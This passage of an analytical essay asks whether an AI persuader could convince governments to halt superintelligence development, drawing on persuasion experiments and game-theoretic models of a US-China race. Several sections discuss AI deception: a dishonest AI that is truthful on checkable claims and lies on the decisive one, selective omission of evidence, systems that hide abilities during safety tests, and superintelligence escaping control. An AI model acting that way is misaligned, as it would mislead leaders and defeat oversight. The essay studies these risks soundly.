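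It is also unclear how far persuasion can improve. Extending the trend in *Science* suggests that a model built with 100 times the computing power would gain about 3 points. That forecast covers larger versions of 2025's chatbots, and a superintelligence might find methods that no current system uses. Still, there may be limits on how far talking can change anyone's mind, and a better persuader would reach them sooner.

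### What better arguments can and cannot supply

A more persuasive AI could help most by finding a leader's real objection. One president might refuse to pause AI development because loss of control sounds like science fiction, and another because China would carry on regardless. Test results might persuade the first president but would have little effect on the second, who might already accept them. Human advocates often don't learn the real objection, because politicians have reasons to give a respectable one instead. An AI that had studied a leader's past decisions might work it out, and could then change its argument during the conversation.

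Experiments on tailoring arguments to the listener have so far been disappointing. In the *Science* study, giving the AI information about the person made it about 0.4 points more persuasive on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the AI typically had only a few personal details or a short explanation of the person's view. It would learn more about why a senator opposes a policy from thirty years of speeches and votes than from the senator's age and party.

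AI is also fairly good at correcting errors in people's reasoning. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to Americans who held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that a national budget works like a household's. After three rounds of messages, about a third of those who had firmly held the belief dropped it completely. Strategic reasoning contains errors of the same kind, and an AI would probably have identified within seconds what was missing from the British memorandum on the Seistan railway.

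Argument cannot supply everything a halt requires. An AI in Washington cannot prove what Beijing intends by reasoning alone. It could try to persuade legislators one by one, but it cannot supply the votes for a law, and it cannot give inspectors access to a data centre whose owner refuses. It could help design the law or the inspections, which might be more useful than its eloquence, but somebody with authority would still have to carry them out.

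### When the other side has an AI too

The LessWrong proposal described earlier involves a single AI speaking to humanity. But rival governments, AI companies and military agencies would have their own capable systems, and many of these institutions would want the work to continue. For every argument that superintelligence is too dangerous, a leader might hear an equally polished one that the danger is manageable and delay is worse.

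Current AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and the AI could persuade people either way. If persuasive skill worked equally well for true and false conclusions, the effects of two equally persuasive AIs arguing opposite sides would tend to cancel out.

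The truth might still have an advantage when both sides argue well, because the advocate for a false position eventually has to defend a false claim. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions, and arguing for the right one helped only when people were already very confident in their own answer. But these people heard one side at a time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for opposing answers before the same human judge, and the judges were right about 88 percent of the time. Those questions had known answers, though. Nobody knows the answer about superintelligence yet, so a debate over whether to halt could be much more evenly matched.

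A leader who hears convincing cases for both racing and halting, and cannot choose between them, will probably let the existing AI programmes continue, since they already have budgets. Opponents of a halt can therefore succeed just by keeping the argument unresolved.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides can use the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. In a debate over halting AI development, the suppliers would have an interest in the result, since they would be among the businesses that a halt would hurt most.

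### Why a leader might discount a superhuman persuader

Normally, a convincing argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true, because false conclusions are harder to argue for. This may stop being so when the persuader is good enough. The case for discounting it goes roughly like this:

1. The AI can make a convincing case for almost any conclusion, true or false.
2. The leader knows this, and could not find the flaw in a convincing case for a false conclusion.
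3. The leader cannot be sure that the AI argues only for what is true.
4. A convincing case is weak evidence if the leader would probably have heard one whether or not the conclusion was true.
5. So hearing the AI's case should not change the leader's mind much.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong the effect could be:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a convincing case if the danger is real / chance of a convincing case if it is not)

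Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A human expert might make a convincing case 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it is not. Hearing a convincing case from the expert would then multiply the leader's odds by 4, raising the probability to about 31 percent. A superhuman AI that would warn of the danger either way might succeed 99 percent of the time if the danger is real and 95 percent if it is not. Hearing its case would multiply the odds by only 1.04, raising the probability to 10.4 percent. On these invented figures, a leader who reasons well would be moved much less by the AI than by the expert, because the AI would be almost as convincing if the danger were not real.

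The result depends heavily on premise 3. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the AI is honest and so well informed that it would never argue for a false conclusion. The chance of a convincing false alarm drops to about 9.5 percent, and the same speech raises the leader's confidence in its conclusion from 10 percent to about 54 percent. If the leader puts that chance at only 50 percent, the speech raises their confidence to 19 percent. A developer who wants a government to listen would therefore gain more from showing that its AI is honest than from making it more eloquent. Showing honesty is hard because a dishonest AI would also try to look honest.

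Ordinary people discount AI persuaders, though by less than they should according to the argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Labelling it as AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone could already tell. Showing people its instructions, including the order to hide its aim, cut the average shift from about 13 points to 6.3. An AI that stated its purpose might lose less influence, since people may have been reacting partly to the concealment. Participants in the American voter study shifted their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

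Suspicion that the AI is biased has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent, and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. A Chinese official would suspect an American company's AI of bias without being warned.

A leader would probably be more suspicious than these participants, and their intelligence service would encourage that suspicion. They could also be suspicious selectively. A leader who wants to race can dismiss one AI's warning as manipulation and still accept another AI's forecast of military dominance, although both deserve the same skepticism. Even a leader who distrusted both equally would fall back on their earlier beliefs, which in most governments today favour carrying on.

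### Claims that experts can check

The discounting argument fails when the leader does not have to take the AI's word for a claim. Suppose the AI says that a certain kind of training produces systems that hide their abilities during safety tests. Government scientists can train a system that way on their own computers and see whether it hides its abilities. If it does, it doesn't matter who suggested the experiment or why. Premise 2 no longer holds for that claim, because the leader's own people would have found the flaw.

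Jones and colleagues show how much being able to check an AI's answers can affect whether people follow it. Their participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI, and some of them learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those participants followed the AI 67 percent of the time if it had been consistently right and 21 percent of the time if it had been consistently wrong. Participants who never saw the answers could not tell the two apart, and the AI persuaded them 38 percent of the time if it had always been right and 48 percent if it had always been wrong.

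Even if an AI has a good record, each new claim still needs checking. An AI that had been right in the first four conversations could still talk people out of a correct answer in the fifth. A dishonest AI could exploit trust in its record by telling the truth about everything the government can verify, then lying about the one question that matters.

Checking also takes time. At the rate seen in the experiments with the debaters, an hour of conversation would contain about 160 factual claims, and testing even one claim about how AI systems behave could take a laboratory weeks. The experts might use another AI to check claims faster, but then they would have to trust that AI. A short case based on a few decisive experiments would suit a government much better than the large number of facts that works on survey participants.

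An AI can mislead a leader even if every claim it makes is true, because it can choose which claims to include. It could report ten tests in which models deceived their developers and leave out fifty in which they did not. An AI arguing the other side would be useful here because finding the fifty would help its case. If experts can test the claims, a leader could learn more from two opposing systems than from either alone, even if neither is honest.

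The most important claim, that a superintelligence would escape human control, is also the hardest to check, because experts can test only existing systems and must then judge how far the results apply to one that nobody has built. The AI making the argument may have better reasons for its answer than any human has, but if the experts cannot follow them, the leader still has to decide whether to trust the AI.

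## When a changed belief changes a state's best choice

A leader who accepts that superintelligence could escape human control may still decide to race, for fear that China will build it first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show how much a belief has to change before the decision should change. In the models below, a fairly modest change is often enough to make pausing the better choice if the rival also pauses. Pausing alone becomes the better choice only after a much larger change in belief.

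Some evidence links beliefs about AI to policy preferences. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They may already have been more hawkish, so the exercises don't show that the belief caused the advice.

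### A model of two rivals

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. "Pause" has a narrower meaning here than in most appeals for a halt. A state that pauses stops for a while to make its work as safe as possible, but it stays in the competition. Even if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, safely. The model has five main quantities:

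- Safety level (s): the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses. For a state that races, Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, which leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.
- Capability gap (Δ): how far one state is ahead of the other.
- Uncertainty (σ): how hard it is to predict the winner. When σ is very small, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.
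- Winner's advantage (W): how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
- Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C): how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whichever of them caused it.

When W = 1, a safe defeat is worth nothing, so a leader with C = 5 thinks that going from defeat to catastrophe would be five times as bad as going from victory to defeat.

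If equal rivals make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a speed gain,

B = (1 − s)/σ,

which multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where e is about 2.718. If s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, then B = 1.5, and racing alone raises an even chance of winning to 82 percent.

Depending on the numbers, the two states end up in one of four situations:

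| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause. |
| Preemption | Both race. |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. |
| Subversion | The state that is ahead pauses, and the state that is behind races. |

### The two thresholds

A state pauses only if C is high enough, and how high depends on what the rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

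C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is the better reply when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1.

For equal rivals (p = 0.5) with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the thresholds for C are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race, although both would be better off if neither did, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a trust game. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does.

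The first threshold is the point at which breaking a mutual pause stops paying. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a win worth 1, so a pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that breaks away wins 82 percent of the time but keeps control in only 85 percent of those wins. At C = 1.59, breaking away is worth

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1.59) ≈ 0.50,

the same as staying in the pause.

The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone gives up a lot for very little safety. Its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent. The rival wins the other 82 percent of the time, and when it does, it has a 15 percent risk of losing control. The overall risk of catastrophe therefore falls only from 15 to about 12 percent.

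A leader's beliefs about the rival therefore matter a great deal. An American president with C = 5 should race if China is racing and pause if China is willing to pause, so the best choice could depend on whether Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is racing.

Subversion can arise when one state is far ahead. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, it can pause while its rival races and still win about two-thirds of the time, so it pauses once C passes 0.97. The other state keeps racing until C reaches 3.66, even if the leader has paused. If an argument convinced both governments equally and left C between those values, the leader would pause while the other state kept racing.

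### How much a belief has to change

Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent risk on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those surveys did not compare racing with pausing, so the figure is more a reasonable assumption than a measurement. Many leaders probably think the risk is much smaller. If they put it at 2 percent and B stays at 1.5, the thresholds rise to about 18.4 and 84.3. A leader with C = 5, who would be in a trust game at a 15 percent risk, then does better by racing, no matter what the rival does.

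This second calculation departs from the published model, in which the speed gain depends on the same s as the risk. In that model, a state that accepts a risk of only 2 percent skips few precautions and gains little speed, so B falls to 0.2 and the thresholds are about 3.5 and 4.4. That result fits a state that really is careful. But a reckless state whose leaders only believe it is careful still gets the full speed gain, so it makes more sense to keep B fixed when only the belief changes.

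With B fixed at 1.5, the formulas also give the smallest risk that a leader would have to believe in before pausing, for equal rivals and W = 1:

| How bad a catastrophe is (C) | Risk needed to pause if the rival pauses | Risk needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than defeat) | 39% | 64% |
| 1 | 19% | 47% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

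An official who updated as the Brazilian officials did might raise their estimate of the risk from 2 percent to 12 percent. With C = 5, that would turn a clear case for racing into a trust game. So a partial change of mind, which the experiments with politicians usually found, could matter a great deal. But 12 percent is still well below the 22 percent needed to justify pausing while a rival races.

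Officials who think defeat is as bad as losing control would break a mutual pause unless they put the risk at 39 percent or more. Few safety tests could justify such a number, so the argument would have to be about values. The physicist Arthur Compton was at the other extreme, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone with a C of 100 or more would make the same choice at a risk of 2 percent as at 20 percent, because both are above every threshold in that row.

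Beliefs about the prize also matter. If leaders thought that losing safely was worth only 30 percent less than winning (W = 0.3), they would keep to a mutual pause at the original 15 percent risk even with C = 0. A dramatic demonstration of superintelligence could therefore work against a pause as well as for it, by making the prize look bigger and closer. Greater uncertainty also favours pausing, because it makes speed less decisive. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the two original thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16.

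Roussel and colleagues argue that people already see losing control of AI as a greater harm than they once did. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows that researchers and the public are worried, and that governments will fund research on the problem. It doesn't show whether a head of government would consider losing control worse than losing to a rival, and a government gives up far less by funding a safety institute than by pausing AI development.

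### Convincing only one side

In the model, both states have the same C, but a persuader may reach one government before the other. Suppose an argument raises Washington's C from 1 to 5 while Beijing's stays at 1, with the two states equal and the risk at 15 percent. Beijing races whatever Washington does. Because 5 is below 8.86, Washington's best reply is still to race, even though the argument fully persuaded it.

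If its C rose above 8.86, Washington would pause alone and lose about four times out of five. That would be the right choice by its own values, but it is also what opponents of a pause warn about.

When both governments are convinced of the danger, a stronger belief in it reduces how much they need to trust each other. At C = 2, a state must be about 79 percent confident that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. At C = 5, it needs to be only about 20 percent confident, though rivals may find even that hard to reach.

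### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race, mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize and the risk.

In an older model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids disaster. A team's enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much it minds a rival's success. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all settle on

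s = μ/(enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1, where μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 1 and removes the risk.

In this race, if the two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds, because close rivals take fewer safety precautions. An AI adviser that accurately told each government how far the other had progressed could therefore make disaster more likely.

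Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model plays the same role as W/(1 + C) in Roussel and colleagues' newer one, so raising C from 0 to 1 has the same effect as halving enmity. For a persuader, this means that making a state more afraid of the technology has the same effect as giving it a calmer view of its rival. Roussel and colleagues say their model is an improvement partly because it lets a catastrophe be much worse than losing, but the older model can represent that with lower enmity. The important difference is that Armstrong and colleagues let teams give up safety a little at a time, while Roussel and colleagues make states choose between a full pause and a fixed risk.

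Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, consider two equal states that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, which covers war and misuse as well as loss of control. Let x be the chance that a cautious state still gets there first against one that accelerates. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if

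(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost,

and in a trust game if the left side is smaller. With x = 0.18, as in the example with equal rivals, the dilemma lasts as long as the shared cost is below 32 percent of the gap between first and second place. A leader could cross that line by learning that the cost is higher than expected, or that coming second is not so bad.

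In the RAND model, though, it is never worthwhile for a state to hold back alone, however great it believes the danger to be. If one state accelerates, both face the full danger, so the other might as well accelerate too. Roussel and colleagues allow for a lone pause because a cautious state that wins anyway builds a safe system. The RAND assumption seems to fit the risk of war better, because a cautious winner may not be able to prevent a war, but a safe winner might well reduce the risk of loss of control.

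Abraham and colleagues also consider states that earn ordinary returns from AI in each period until AGI arrives. Suppose the gain from breaking away exceeds the shared cost by 10 units. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each period, mutual caution holds as long as each state's returns are about half a unit higher per period than they would be if it accelerated alone. At a 50 percent chance, they have to be 10 units higher. So for a state in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Caution may not bring higher returns in the meantime, since faster progress usually brings better products.

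Another RAND paper reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

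Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust game on its supporters' own assumptions. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.
3. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
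4. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have a strong reason to attack before the system was finished.
5. So the bigger the prize, the more dangerous the race, and informed states that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint.

They add that whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power at home, which might end the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

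If this is right, W and C do not change independently. A leader who comes to believe in a decisive advantage should also expect a larger and more likely catastrophe. But even if the dangers grow with the prize, they might not grow enough to outweigh it. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. A government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If the government thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, it should build. For restraint to be the better choice, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

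*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, has a simpler calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds alone, it wins unless it loses control. Breaking a mutual pause pays only while

risk of losing control < value of winning/(value of winning + cost of catastrophe).

Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should keep to a mutual pause once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. At that point, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game.

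The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma to one official and a trust game to another, depending on their beliefs and values. Calling it a prisoner's dilemma as if that were a fact about AI takes for granted what a persuader wants officials to reconsider.

### The case for racing

The main argument for racing is that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate everyone else for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version in 2024. He thinks a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. If both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, he argues, they would also understand how much they could gain by breaking an agreement, so any treaty would be very unstable.

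Hunter Ash, a writer quoted in the forum post, adds that the example of nuclear deterrence is not reassuring. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked, whereas building superintelligence is the same as using it and leaves the loser unable to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence could work only if the risk of catastrophe were well above 50 percent. On the post's formula, that is true only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. But the formula assumes that both sides see the same risk. A rival who believes the danger is small would still have a reason to build in secret, so Ash's worry partly remains.

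The claim of lasting dominance depends on several premises, and argument can change a leader's confidence in each of them.

The jump in military power would have to be sudden. Katzke and Futerman point out that if capabilities improved gradually, rivals could develop their own systems and stay roughly level. Rivals could also steal the leader's work, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

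Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on much of this. According to the editors' summary, the political scientist James Fearon thinks no AGI could make a first strike reliable, because the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off any network, and the attacker could never test the whole plan in advance. If Fearon is right, W is well below 1 for any state with a secure nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know, and compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

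But Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is technically impossible. Someone who shares Fearon's view would have to convince both governments of it, because a government that accepts it could still be attacked by a frightened rival.

Racing could also be a way to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would give the United States time to slow down and make the technology safe at the critical moment, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model of Roussel and colleagues gives this some support, since a state that is far enough ahead can pause even if its rivals do not.

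Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes a lot. China would have to let the United States finish, and then either accept American terms or lose to American force without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about whether superintelligence would be under control. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival has a reason to attack if it expects to lose, and that if it expects to win, it must be close behind, so there is no lead to use for safety. A lead long enough for safety work would probably alarm Beijing.

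The United States does not act like a government convinced that everything depends on being first. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. A government that put W at 1 would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. Officials may believe they are in something closer to an ordinary economic contest, which would make the case for racing weaker than their speeches suggest. Or they may not have worked out what their own slogans imply.

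### Assuming the worst

Realist scholars of international relations hold that states put survival first because nobody else will protect them. On a strict version of this view, a government cannot know its rival's intentions and must assume the worst. In the trust game, it must therefore assume the rival will race, and its best reply is to race too.

This rule can lead two states into a race that neither wanted. At C = 5, a state that weighs the chances would pause even if it thought its rival was 75 percent likely to race. A state that treats the worst case as certain would race, and a rival that followed the same rule would race too.

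The rule of assuming the worst also gives no clear advice when the technology itself is a threat. A government that assumes the worst about China but not about its own control over superintelligence has chosen which danger to be cautious about. If it assumed that whoever won would certainly lose control, it should pause whatever China did, because racing would only make it more likely to be the one that caused the disaster. Realists can reasonably answer that states know from long experience what rivals do with power, while loss of control is still a prediction. That is a reason to give the threat from a rival more weight, but not to ignore the risk of losing control.

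### What counts as pausing

All these models simplify the choice a government would face. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make itself more resilient to whatever happens instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Roussel and colleagues suggest that continued but more careful development might be the best choice in some circumstances. A government with these options could accept every warning about superintelligence and still refuse to halt development.

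A permanent halt is also harder to accept than the pause in the model. If both states pause, a frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning keeps that chance and avoids the risk, so it has no reason to break away. A permanent halt would end its chance of winning. If the halt were worth half as much as winning, the same frontrunner would need a C of about 2.3 to stay in it. The United States, if it believes it is ahead, may therefore be willing to slow down for safety but not to stop.

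Roussel and colleagues also simplify by considering only two competitors, and they expect that more would make pausing less attractive. Another simplification is that the race ends once somebody wins. If the loser could still build an uncontrolled system later, winning would offer less protection, and the case for a mutual halt would be stronger.

### Whose interest is it?

These calculations treat a state as one person with one set of values. Roussel and colleagues admit that real policy comes from many people pursuing their own goals, and that an American president facing an election every four years may favour short-term choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Agencies and companies also have their own interests.

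C, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe would be to how good victory would be, can differ between a country and the people who run it. Suppose a catastrophe is five times as bad for the country as victory is good. An official who fears the catastrophe just as much but values victory four times as much has a C of 1.25. At a 15 percent risk, equal rivals with C = 5 can sustain a mutual pause, but this official would break it. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power makes such a difference plausible, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would gain far more from it than their fellow citizens. A commenter on the forum post suggests that a leader might also hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to benefit them.

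Personal interests can also favour restraint. A leader who is already rich and powerful has little more to gain but could still lose their life. But a halt usually requires several such people to agree, while continuing requires no new decision. If each of them can block a halt, the one with the lowest C determines whether it happens.

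## Why a convinced government may still not trust its rival

Suppose everyone in both Washington and Beijing who could block a halt has privately accepted that superintelligence could escape human control. Neither government would want to break a mutual pause. They could still end up racing, because each has to guess what the other will do and a wrong guess could be very harmful.

### How sure a government has to be

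The following payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the government that is choosing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 10 | −20 |
| Government races | 5 | −5 |

Two governments choosing whether to pause or race are in a trust game. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) and racing is worth 5p − 5(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is above 0.75. A government that is 70 percent sure that its rival will pause should therefore race, even though it would much prefer that both sides pause.

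The bar is high because one mistake costs much more than the other. Racing against a rival that would have paused costs 5 points, the difference between 10 and 5. Pausing against a rival that races costs 15, the difference between −5 and −20. The confidence a government needs is

15/(15 + 5) = 75 percent.

If the government can detect a secret programme early enough to restart its own, pausing alone might lose it 8 points instead of 20. Pausing while the rival races would then be only 3 points worse than racing too, and the required probability that the rival will pause would fall to 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5 percent. Early detection would probably also reduce what a cheat could gain. If racing alone were worth 0 instead of 5, the required probability would be about 23 percent.

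More fear of AI would also lower the bar, but these leaders have already accepted the case. No argument about AI can show them what the rival's laboratories are doing. Inspection can lower the bar without making anyone more afraid, and it can also give each government a reason to raise its estimate of p.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough on its island to respond only after an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Detecting cheating early would put a government closer to Britain's position.

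### Why a statement of intent proves little

Governments cannot establish trust just by telling each other that they are convinced and will pause, because a government that has decided to race would say the same thing. In the example, a government gains if its rival pauses, whatever it does itself. If it pauses too, it gets 10 instead of −20, and if it races, it gets 5 instead of −5. So even a government that has decided to race would like its rival to think it will pause.

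In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found the same problem in crises where states want to look tough. In his model, a statement that a state can make without risk or sacrifice does not change the other side's behaviour, because any state would say whatever served it best, true or not. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

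Fearon also finds it far-fetched that two states in a pure trust game would fail to cooperate, since they could simply talk to each other. This seems right if each side already knows what the other wants, but Washington and Beijing each know only their own preferences. If both knew that the other preferred a mutual pause, a meeting in the US-China AI dialogue might be enough to settle on one.

### Knowing what the other side believes

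It isn't even enough for each government to think that the other is probably convinced. Suppose Washington is 90 percent sure that Beijing accepts the danger. An unconvinced Beijing would race. A convinced Beijing would pause only if it trusted Washington to do the same, and Washington puts the chance of that at 80 percent. The chance that Beijing pauses is then

0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent,

just below the bar, so Washington races. Beijing can make the same calculation about Washington, and if it expects Washington to race, it will race too.

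Two private briefings may achieve less than one joint demonstration. If Chinese and American scientists run the same tests in the same room, each delegation sees the results and sees that the other has seen them too. If an AI convinced each leader separately and in secret, neither would know that the other had been convinced.

Governments also tend to think their peaceful intentions are obvious. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said any nation that felt targeted should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a state can mistake a rival's fear for proof of guilt. An American government that believes everyone knows its AI programme is defensive could make the same mistake about a frightened Chinese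 response. Voicing that suspicion may make things worse, because a state that learns it is distrusted has more reason to expect the other to race.

### Promises that a later government can break

Even governments that understood each other perfectly would face a commitment problem, which arises when both sides know that one would later have a reason to break its promise. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The threat of retaliation often deters cheating, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate. Similarly, if the first state to build superintelligence could permanently disarm its rival, the rival's threat to punish cheating afterwards would not deter it.

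Two convinced governments are not in this position at first, since neither wants to race alone, but that could change. Suppose that, some years into a pause, researchers find what looks like a reliable way to control superintelligence. Racing alone might then be worth 15 points, more than the 10 from continuing the pause, and the trust game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can foresee this, so even a pause intended to give safety researchers time could become less stable when they succeed. A new American president could have the same effect more quickly. Beijing would have to give up real progress now for a promise that the next American government might not keep.

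Fearon explains preventive war in a similar way. A declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and the rising rival cannot commit itself to being generous later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has built it. Fearon thinks leaders rarely reason like the gunslingers. Even in July 1914, when many leaders believed in striking first, they worried about the political damage it would do.

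Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then check whether the other has kept its part before taking the next step, and each side loses little if the other has cheated. For AI, the two governments might stop one class of training runs at a time. This works only if cheating on a single step cannot decide the contest.

### Signals that an untrustworthy state would not send

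Small steps can also show whether a rival is trustworthy. A costly signal is an action that a state would not find worthwhile if its stated intentions were false. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that such signals can build trust only if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's theory in which two states meet twice and the second meeting usually matters more. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. These are the payoffs in the second round:

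| Outcome for a state | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

Let t be the chance each state gives that the other is trustworthy, and let α be the size of the first round compared with the second. When t is below one half, these payoffs imply that the first round separates the two types if

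2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If α is below this range, an untrustworthy state gives up so little by cooperating in the first round that it will do so in order to cheat in the second. If α is above the range, a trustworthy state will not dare to cooperate. The first step has to be worth between 40 and 67 percent of the second at 20 percent trust, and between 20 and 25 percent at 10 percent trust. Some first step always works, however deep the distrust, but two very suspicious states have little room for error in choosing it.

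When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, medium-sized first steps built the most trust, as Kydd predicts. But the players cooperated much less than the theory implies. Even when both players were trustworthy, they often ended up competing, and low initial trust made this worse. Officials have more time and better information than laboratory players, but they also have more to lose, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

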